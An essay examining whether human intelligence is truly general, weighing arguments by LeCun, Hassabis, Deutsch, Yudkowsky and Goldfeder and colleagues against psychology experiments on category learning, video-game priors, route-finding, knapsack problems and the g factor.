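### The charge of circularity

About two months after the exchange, LeCun set out his position at length with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They reject two reasons for calling people general. One is that an educated adult can do many things, such as plan, reason abstractly and handle small objects. The other is that people can specialise in whatever they choose, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They argue that both reasons are circular, because people who give them define generality in human terms and then hold up humanity as the best example of it.

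Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever. He is bad at chess compared with computers, and writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. They conclude that he is good only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at chess.

This is a fair point about performance, but Goldfeder and colleagues think the best measure of intelligence is how fast a system learns. By that measure, Carlsen may do much better. Someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000 games, while programs that learn by playing against themselves, such as Leela, train on many millions. Those programs play far more games per hour, so the comparison depends on whether learning speed is measured by time or by number of games.

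It is circular to call people general only because the definition of "general" refers to them. Hassabis's historical argument avoids this problem because we can find out, without assuming that people are general, how much they have learned that evolution didn't prepare them for.

Responding to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who sided with him, Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused two ideas. They say that people have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to learn any computable task. They don't think it's obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete, and they argue that even if brains are, people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general, they say, because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

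### Three criteria and a replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues mapped published definitions of AGI on two axes: whether a definition is about doing or learning, and how wide a range of tasks it covers. They found three clusters. "Adaptive generalists" learn efficiently in open-ended environments, "cognitive mirrors" match the range of human abilities, and "economic engines" do valuable work. The researchers considered a third axis, whether a system has subjective experience, but left it out because nobody can test for it.

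They then judge the definitions by whether they describe something feasible, whether they are consistent (anything they call general really is general), and whether they give us a way to measure progress.

| Definition | Failure, according to Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Not consistent |
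| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | Not consistent |
| Hassabis: doing pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do | Not consistent |
| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not assessable |

Together, the first two criteria rule out almost any definition. A definition that covers every task isn't feasible, and one that covers anything less isn't consistent. This follows from taking "general" to mean "universal", which isn't how people usually use the word. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner doesn't perform heart surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their objection may look like mere semantics, but reply that semantics matters a great deal when a field is choosing its goal.

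They propose to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed people at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They expect it to involve a collection of specialists rather than one model that does everything, and argue that protein folding and laundry folding, for example, should be done by different AIs.

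The first half of this definition uses people as the standard twice, to decide which tasks count and how well the system must do them. No machine could meet it if taken literally, because people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly and no machine can exceed that. Requiring the system to match or exceed people would solve this problem.

The second half depends on what "utility" means. Goldfeder and colleagues included the condition to exclude endless useless tasks, but they say they haven't defined utility precisely. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, and think the choice makes little difference to their argument. But both depend on what people want, so human interests determine which tasks count.

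However, those tasks can go beyond what humans can do. For example, people would value a machine that could predict exactly how a new drug would affect every organ, though no person can do this. SAI can therefore include abilities nobody has, which human-referenced definitions can miss. It still depends on people, though, and Legg's later suggestion of restricting universal intelligence to tasks of human interest has much the same effect.

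Leaving utility undefined also makes SAI hard to measure. Suppose one system learns card games in a minute and surgical techniques in a year, while another takes a week for each. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much each kind of task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss long checklists of skills as a hopeless way to measure intelligence, but measuring the speed of learning still requires choosing tasks to test. Until someone chooses them, SAI seems to fail their own third criterion.

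Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to the paper yet.

### People as universal explainers

Deutsch makes the most ambitious claim for human generality. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that the world is explicable and that people can explain anything in it that has an explanation. He isn't claiming that people are good at every task. He defines an explanation as an account of what exists, how it behaves and why, and he considers it good if it is hard to change without spoiling it. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation of the seasons because a different tilt would imply different seasons, whereas a myth about a goddess's annual trip to the underworld could be replaced just as well by a story about another god.

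In the book Deutsch responds to the astronomer Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If our brains are merely too slow or have too little memory, we can use computers to help, as we have long used pencil and paper.
2. All general-purpose computers can carry out the same computations, given enough time and memory, so no other mind could compute anything that we and our computers couldn't.
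3. If something remained beyond us even with this help, it would have no explanation at all. Deutsch thinks that believing in such things amounts to believing in the supernatural.

Deutsch doesn't think that the ability to compute is enough to make something intelligent. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he infers from the universality of computation that AGI must be possible, but says that nobody yet knows what brains do that makes them special. That origami can compute is therefore no objection to his view, since he would say that the folded paper lacks the right program. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he also says that he is a computer program but not an algorithm, because an algorithm is defined by the problem it solves, and no particular problem defines a person.

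Deutsch's standard offers a reply to LeCun's calculation. Nobody could learn a typical yes-or-no task on a million fibres, but LeCun can explain in a few lines how many such tasks there are and why nobody could learn them. Deutsch also doesn't think knowledge comes from finding the function that fits the data. According to the editor's introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating scientific theories as bold conjectures, which evidence can test but not supply.

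The weakest part of the argument is the step from computing something to understanding it. One comment on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a child in kindergarten could learn enough symbol manipulation to carry out any computation. The child would have no idea what it was for, and couldn't work it out again after forgetting it. Paper extends our memory, but it doesn't follow that we can understand whatever we write on it. An explanation might exist but require someone to consider too many parts at once, and there would be nothing supernatural about that limit.

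An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a different problem, asking whether the American adults with the weakest literacy could all explain quantum computing. More than a fifth of American adults were in the lowest group in a national literacy survey, meaning they had trouble with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Their results don't show that they couldn't explain it, since a person may have had poor schooling or no interest in the subject. But if we can attribute every failure to too little time or interest, no failure could count against the theory, and observing ordinary people wouldn't give it much support either.

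### More general than a chimpanzee

Yudkowsky's claim is easier to defend. In *General intelligence*, he starts by comparing species. Bees are born able to build hives and beavers to build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure. Our brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, yet we learn a far greater variety of things, including many that evolution can't have prepared us for. Yudkowsky calls whatever makes this possible "general intelligence".

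Yudkowsky doesn't think human intelligence is fully general. We learn to walk more easily than we learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much simpler. He also thinks we are terrible programmers, because we have to write software with brains that evolved for tasks like avoiding tigers. A machine that could redesign itself might exceed our generality by as much as we exceed that of chimpanzees. A machine could also be general but weaker than a person, so he warns against treating AGI as a synonym for human-level AI.

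He uses an example to show that nothing could be perfectly general. Someone puts a long random string through a secure hash function, then writes a tiny program that only prints the original string. If the task is to find the string that produced the hash, this program prints it at once, while a superintelligence that couldn't look inside the program would never find it.

Like LeCun's calculation, this rules out complete generality for every physical system. But Yudkowsky thinks it would be a fallacy to conclude that people's ability to learn so much more than chimpanzees is unremarkable. The same reasoning would imply that there is no important difference in height between a giraffe and a mouse, because neither is infinitely tall.

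LeCun may disagree about the size of the difference. In the 2019 interview, he began to say that people are "only slightly more general than" something else, but the interviewer interrupted him. His calculation doesn't show that the difference is slight. An animal with a thousandth as many synapses as we have could store at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹²) different yes-or-no tasks. Its limit and ours are both practically zero as a share of all possible tasks, but ours is more than 2^(3 × 10¹⁵) times higher. Storage is also a poor measure of generality, since sperm whales have much larger brains than people do.

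One difficulty for Yudkowsky's view is that people had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone could write or smelt iron. Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees therefore comes from knowledge that earlier generations built up, rather than from what one person can work out alone. But chimpanzees can't learn most of that knowledge even when people try to teach them, so the ability to learn it must be a large part of the difference.

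Yudkowsky's standard doesn't always produce a ranking. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a common assumption that all intelligent beings can be placed on a single scale, with people as the textbook case of general intelligence. One system is clearly more general than another if it can learn nearly everything the other can and much more, which is probably true of people compared with chimpanzees. But when each system can learn many things the other can't, as may often be true of people and AI, we have to decide how much each ability counts.

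In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. Roughly, they consider a system more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they don't know how to measure that range.

### What is left once the words are settled

LeCun called his disagreement with Hassabis largely one of vocabulary. He told Manyika that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but that he rejects the word "general". A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* also calls the reasonable version of his position "purely terminological", a preference for the term "human-level AI". Hassabis accepts that finite systems must specialise. Nobody in the dispute thinks that people could learn a random function of a million bits, or denies that people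 have learned to do many things their ancestors never did.

Some of the disagreement is factual, however, particularly over how much a system loses by being broad. Besides their argument about limited energy, Goldfeder and colleagues point out that training a model on several tasks can make it worse at each. Their best example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers concentrated on that problem.

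Yudkowsky expects different tasks to have more in common than they appear to. Sailing a ship and fighting with a spear, for example, both require controlling movements in real time and correcting errors. He compares scepticism about generality to doubting that someone who can drive blue cars could also drive red ones. He accepts that this comparison is extreme and that some tasks have specialised solutions, since programs can play Go at a superhuman level and do nothing else.

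Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of how breadth can help. Alice memorises the routes from her new house to the shops and to her office, while Beth studies a map of the town. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can get anywhere and plan around heavy traffic. In AI, the first good chess algorithms were useless for Go, but a variant of the first successful Go algorithm beat the previous records in chess. The cycle double cover proof also came from a general-purpose language model rather than a specialised theorem prover.

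These examples count against the claim that specialists always win, but Goldfeder and colleagues make a weaker claim that is harder to test. They allow that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share an underlying structure, and that a broad model can match a specialist if it develops specialised parts inside. Such a model can be described as either one general system or a team of specialists, so it is more useful to measure how much learning one task speeds up learning another.

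Researchers can also measure how well people learn tasks that have a pattern but don't suit the human brain. LeCun and Hassabis should expect different results, at least if Hassabis thinks generality makes a practical difference. Researchers can't ethically scramble a baby's optic nerve, but they can use safer methods to change what people see, hear or feel and then observe how much they can relearn.

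## What do experiments show about the range of human learning?

If LeCun is right, people should do badly at patterns that don't suit the human brain, whereas Hassabis's view implies that they should be able to learn those patterns given enough time. Psychologists were collecting relevant evidence decades before this debate, often with invented categories that nobody could already know.

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects varied in three features, such as colour, shape and size, each with two options. *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains that there are 70 ways to form the groups but only six kinds of rule, because sorting by colour has the same structure as sorting by size.

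### An easy rule and a hard one

The table shows the easiest and the hardest of the six. Under the easy rule, group A contains the black objects. Under the hard rule, we count how many of the words "large", "black" and "square" apply to an object, and put it in group A if the number is even.

| Object | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large black square | A | B |
| Small black square | A | A |
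| Large black circle | A | A |
| Small black circle | A | B |
| Large white square | B | A |
| Small white square | B | B |
| Large white circle | B | B |
| Small white circle | B | A |

A computer can store either column in eight bits. But the easy rule mentions only one feature, while the hard rule needs ten mentions of features if we can use only "and", "or" and "not". Under the hard rule, an object is in group A if it is black and (large and not square, or square and not large), or if it is not black and (large and square, or not large and not square). This is only slightly shorter than listing the four members of group A, which takes twelve mentions.

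Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested whether the length of a rule's shortest description predicts how hard the rule is to learn. He gave 215 people 41 kinds of rule about imaginary amoebas with three or four features. They looked at all the examples and non-examples together for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified the amoebas one by one. People made more mistakes on rules with longer descriptions, and did better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples. These two effects together explained about half of the variation in performance. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounted well for how people learned a range of regular and irregular two-dimensional categories.

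The lengths of the six rules from 1961 match their order of difficulty less closely than Feldman reported. He gave lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order exactly. But finding the shortest description is intractable in general, so he used approximate methods, and they missed a shorter version of one rule. He gives its length as 6, but we can describe a group of this kind as "white circles and small squares", which takes four mentions. That is as short as "black squares and white circles", the second-easiest rule in the original study. The large difference in length between the easiest and hardest rules remains.

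The lengths also depend on the language, as they do in Legg and Hutter's measure. If the language had a basic term for "an even number of", the hard rule would need only three mentions. Feldman concludes that difficulty reflects intrinsic mathematical complexity and not a uniquely human bias. I think his results support a narrower claim, that people find rules easy if they are short in a language of "and", "or" and "not". A learner with a different inductive bias could find the even-number rule easy.

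### How many people learn the hard rule?

*Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* describes a 2012 repeat of the 1961 study with 200 people online, each of whom tried to learn one of four rules by trial and error. Everyone given the easiest rule mastered it within ten blocks of 16 trials, enough to see each of the eight objects about 20 times. The share who mastered the harder rules in that time was 73.1%, 56.4% and, for the hardest, 44.8%.

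Some failures in such experiments come from misunderstanding the task rather than from the rule itself. In an earlier attempt, 228 people did much worse on everything except the easiest rule, and some of their comments suggested that they thought the rule kept changing. Making people answer questions about the instructions before they started brought the results closer to those from laboratories, while paying them more made little difference.

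People often settle on a simple rule that is only partly right. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 207 people to classify eight cartoon bugs as good or bad. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. When the bugs came in random order, people got 44% of the exceptions right in the first block, worse than guessing. After 240 trials, 44.4% of people followed the full rule, and 30.2% still relied on the single feature.

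Neural networks can show this bias too. Rubruck and colleagues trained a small neural network on each participant's exact sequence of bugs, and 41.3% of the networks in the random-order group learned the full rule. Some of the resemblance to people is expected, because the researchers chose the networks' settings to match human accuracy. But the networks had no built-in preference for one-feature rules, so a bias towards simple rules can arise from an ordinary learning process.

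*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports a similar result for more natural puzzles. Forty people solved abstract visual puzzles, and difficulty increased with the complexity of the rule. This is weaker evidence than Feldman's, because the experimenters rated the complexity themselves and may have given high ratings to rules that people find hard.

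### A video game without the usual clues

LeCun's scrambled optic nerve would remove the regularities that people rely on to see. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did something similar with a computer game in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. Players had to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster, but got no instructions. The researchers changed how the game looked without changing its layout or shortest solution, and recruited 120 new people for each version.

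| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
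| All of these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what keys and ladders are for helped people, but the more general assumptions that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike mattered more. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about three minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

In the hardest version, people's movements looked almost random. Many gave up, even though the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Some said they could finish only by memorising the game. If the 20-minute average leaves out those who quit, it understates the difficulty.

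To check whether the altered versions were simply more confusing to look at, Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller game to a program that learned by trial and error and had no knowledge of ladders or monsters. Most of the changes did not significantly affect the program. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because it used a convolutional network, which is designed to treat a visual pattern the same way anywhere on the screen.

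The human players were still far more efficient than this program. In another simple game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about four million with either. AI models of 2026 differ from this program because they bring a great deal of knowledge from their training to a new game.

Prior knowledge can also make people perform worse. Dubey and colleagues built a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. All 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

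### Finding short routes

People are surprisingly good at the travelling salesman problem, even though it is NP-hard. In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) gave people maps with 10 to 120 cities and found that the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the number of cities. Checking every route would take more than 300 billion times as long for 20 cities as for 10.

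They can do this because they don't look for a guaranteed shortest route. In *Investigating the role of the visual system* (Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie, 2019), students' routes on maps with 50 cities were on average 12.6% longer than the shortest possible. That is good for a quick attempt by eye, though computers can get much closer.

People can also improve a route without trying every possible one. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) let 28 people try as many routes as they liked on 28 maps, and told them the length of each route. The participants produced 6,441 routes. When they changed a route, they tended to keep the sections that belonged to the best solution and replace others, although nobody had told them which sections those were. After many attempts on the same map, they became worse at telling good sections from bad ones, possibly because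 they had run out of ideas.

Part of this skill may depend on ordinary distance. Sajedinia and colleagues gave some of their 91 students maps with red and blue cities, on which travelling between cities of different colours counted as twice the distance on the screen. By that measure, their routes were 20.7% longer than the best possible. Students who could ignore the colours produced routes only 12.7% longer than the best, so colour alone wasn't the problem.

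Sajedinia and colleagues take this as evidence that people normally solve the problem with the visual system, which evolved in a world of ordinary distances. Another possible explanation is that the students had to keep an extra rule in mind and couldn't see the true costs. The students could partly handle the unfamiliar costs, since a computer model of the visual system that ignored them did much worse, at 34.5% above the best.

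It is less clear which maps people find hard. In *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, MacGregor and Ormerod (1996) tested the idea that difficulty depends on the cities inside the boundary, which also slow the rubber-band method described earlier. But *Planning Your Route* cites a study by Vickers and colleagues in which people did worse when more of the cities were on the boundary. People may therefore not use a map's structure the way a particular algorithm does.

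### Packing a knapsack

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to choose the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. A natural method is to keep adding whichever item has the most value per kilogram. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are a 6 kg lamp worth $66 and two 5 kg clocks worth $50 each. The lamp is worth $11 per kilogram and the clocks $10, so this greedy method takes the lamp and then has no room for a clock. It ends with $66 of value, while the two clocks together would fit and be worth $100.

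Choosing one clock first and then using the greedy method gives the right answer. The number of items that must be chosen correctly before the greedy method works, in this case one, is called Sahni-k. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) used it to measure difficulty in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*. They gave 20 people two attempts at each of eight problems, with up to four minutes per attempt.

The participants found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, compared with about 10% for random trial and error. Their success rate fell as Sahni-k rose, and ranged from 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest. But their sets were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, while filling the knapsack at random would have given 85.3%. They came closest to the maximum value on the problems they solved least often, which shows that a very good solution can be easy to find even when the best one is hard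 to find. *Not so smart?*, a later study of drugs that people take to improve their thinking, used the same eight problems. Its participants solved about half, and again did worse as Sahni-k rose.

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, looked for a measure of difficulty that works across different problems. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether any set of items within a weight limit is worth at least a certain amount. If that amount is low, almost any sensible set will reach it, and if it is very high, clearly none can. Computer scientists have found that algorithms usually take longest in between, where the answer to a randomly generated question is about equally likely to be yes or no.

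People's accuracy also fell near the point where the answer could easily go either way. This happened on all three kinds of problem tested: knapsacks with six items, maps with 20 cities, and a version of 3-SAT in which participants flipped switches to turn on a set of light bulbs. Each participant worked on one kind, and average accuracy was between 83% and 87%. People also spent longer on questions near that point when they could choose how long to take.

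For individual questions, Franco and colleagues measured how close the target was to the best achievable result. This measure explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between maps and 47% between knapsack problems, but only 17% between light-bulb problems. All these questions were randomly generated, so the measures might work less well on everyday tasks.

### Do people escape intractability?

These experiments give no reason to think that people can solve NP-hard problems in general. Participants found good but imperfect answers to many questions, and they struggled with questions that are also hard for algorithms. A computer can find near-optimal solutions to the knapsack problem in polynomial time, so people don't need a special ability to do the same.

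The experiments also used small problems. Six items allow only 64 selections, and the five variables in the light-bulb task allow 32 combinations. A computer could check them all almost instantly. We therefore learn more from the results about which small problems people find hard than about how their performance changes as problems grow. The results are consistent with the tractable cognition thesis but don't prove it.

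### What the g factor measures

Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, in 1904 to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Later researchers have found the same pattern in many sets of tests, and g typically accounts for about 40% to 50% of the differences between people's scores. These results are good evidence that mental abilities vary together, but they don't measure how wide a range of things people can learn.

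If we tested a hundred pocket calculators on addition, multiplication and division, and some had faster chips than others, the fast ones would score higher on every test. The calculators would therefore have a strong g factor, although they can only do arithmetic. Similarly, if every person could suddenly learn twice as many kinds of task, but the differences between people stayed the same, g would not change.

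In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a g factor can arise without a single general ability, when different tests draw on overlapping sets of many independent processes. If the mind had 100 equally important processes of this kind and each test used a random 50, any two tests would share about 25, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. Most of the tests would then appear to measure one underlying ability, even though this hypothetical mind has none.

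The same difficulty arises with animals. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence. But they warned that researchers still needed to show that a g factor in animals reflects flexible reasoning or learning, since something else, such as boldness, could raise an animal's scores across tests. In a commentary published with the review, Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway questioned whether a g factor implies any general ability at all. Even if mice have general intelligence in this sense, they can learn a much narrower range of things than we can.

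### Are there special-purpose mechanisms?

Animals learn some connections more easily than others. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water with flashes of light and clicks. Rats that later felt ill avoided the flavour, while rats that received electric shocks avoided the light and noise. This makes sense for an animal whose illnesses usually come from food, but is hard to explain if rats learn every kind of connection in the same way.

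The best-known human example uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, but most people get it wrong. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox compared a version of this task with one about enforcing a minimum drinking age, where each card had a drink on one side and the drinker's age on the other. Nearly three-quarters of their students correctly chose the cards showing beer and age 16, while none solved the abstract version.

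Leda Cosmides later argued that people evolved a mechanism for detecting cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. But people might instead have learned to reason well about permissions and rules through years of experience with them. Both explanations predict the experiment's finding that performance depends heavily on content.

A much stronger claim is that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. Rich and colleagues take this to mean that each module can use only limited information, which is supposed to keep its work tractable. They note that a weaker version, in which mechanisms merely have different functions, is hardly controversial but doesn't guarantee tractability. The concept experiments are hard to explain under the strong version, because many people learned arbitrary rules about invented objects, for which evolution can't have provided a module. Supporters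 could reply that several modules worked together, but they would need to explain how modules with limited information could do this.

Burkart and colleagues think some specialised skills develop automatically, while others begin with general learning and become automatic through practice. Reading seems to be one of the learned skills. A fluent reader can hardly help reading a word, but writing is far too recent for evolution to have produced a mechanism for reading.

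### With and without a pencil

Several of these tasks would have been much easier with pen and paper. The researchers who repeated the 1961 study online excluded seven people who admitted using them in the first attempt, because anyone who writes down the eight objects and their groups can master the hardest rule as quickly as the easiest. Murawski and Bossaerts found no evidence that people used dynamic programming, which solves their knapsack problems efficiently by filling in a table, and noted that it needs more working memory than people have. On paper, the table for one of their problems would have up to 19,000 entries. At five seconds per entry, a person could fill it in in a little over a day without sleep.

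Teaching also affects what people learn. Rubruck and colleagues showed three groups each bug equally often but in different orders. When the exceptions came in gradually, 65.3% of people learned the full rule, compared with 44.4% when the bugs came in random order and 19.4% when many exceptions came early and were then phased out. Someone has to know the rule already to choose the best order, so a learner with a good teacher benefits from what other people have worked out.

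In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 two-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities and causes. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children were right about twice as often as either kind of ape. This suggests that much of the human advantage at that age lies in learning from others. The study doesn't show how much a person could learn alone, since even two-year-olds have already had a lot of help.

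We therefore can't neatly divide human range between brains and culture. A written table is useless to someone who can't learn to read it, and most people would never invent dynamic programming on their own. The experiments provide strong evidence that individuals without tools or teaching have an inductive bias towards short rules and familiar visual regularities, but much less evidence about the limits of human scope. Feldman's rules sorted at most 16 different objects, and people in these studies practised for minutes or hours, so they might have been able to learn a pattern in a month that most of them failed to learn in the experiment.
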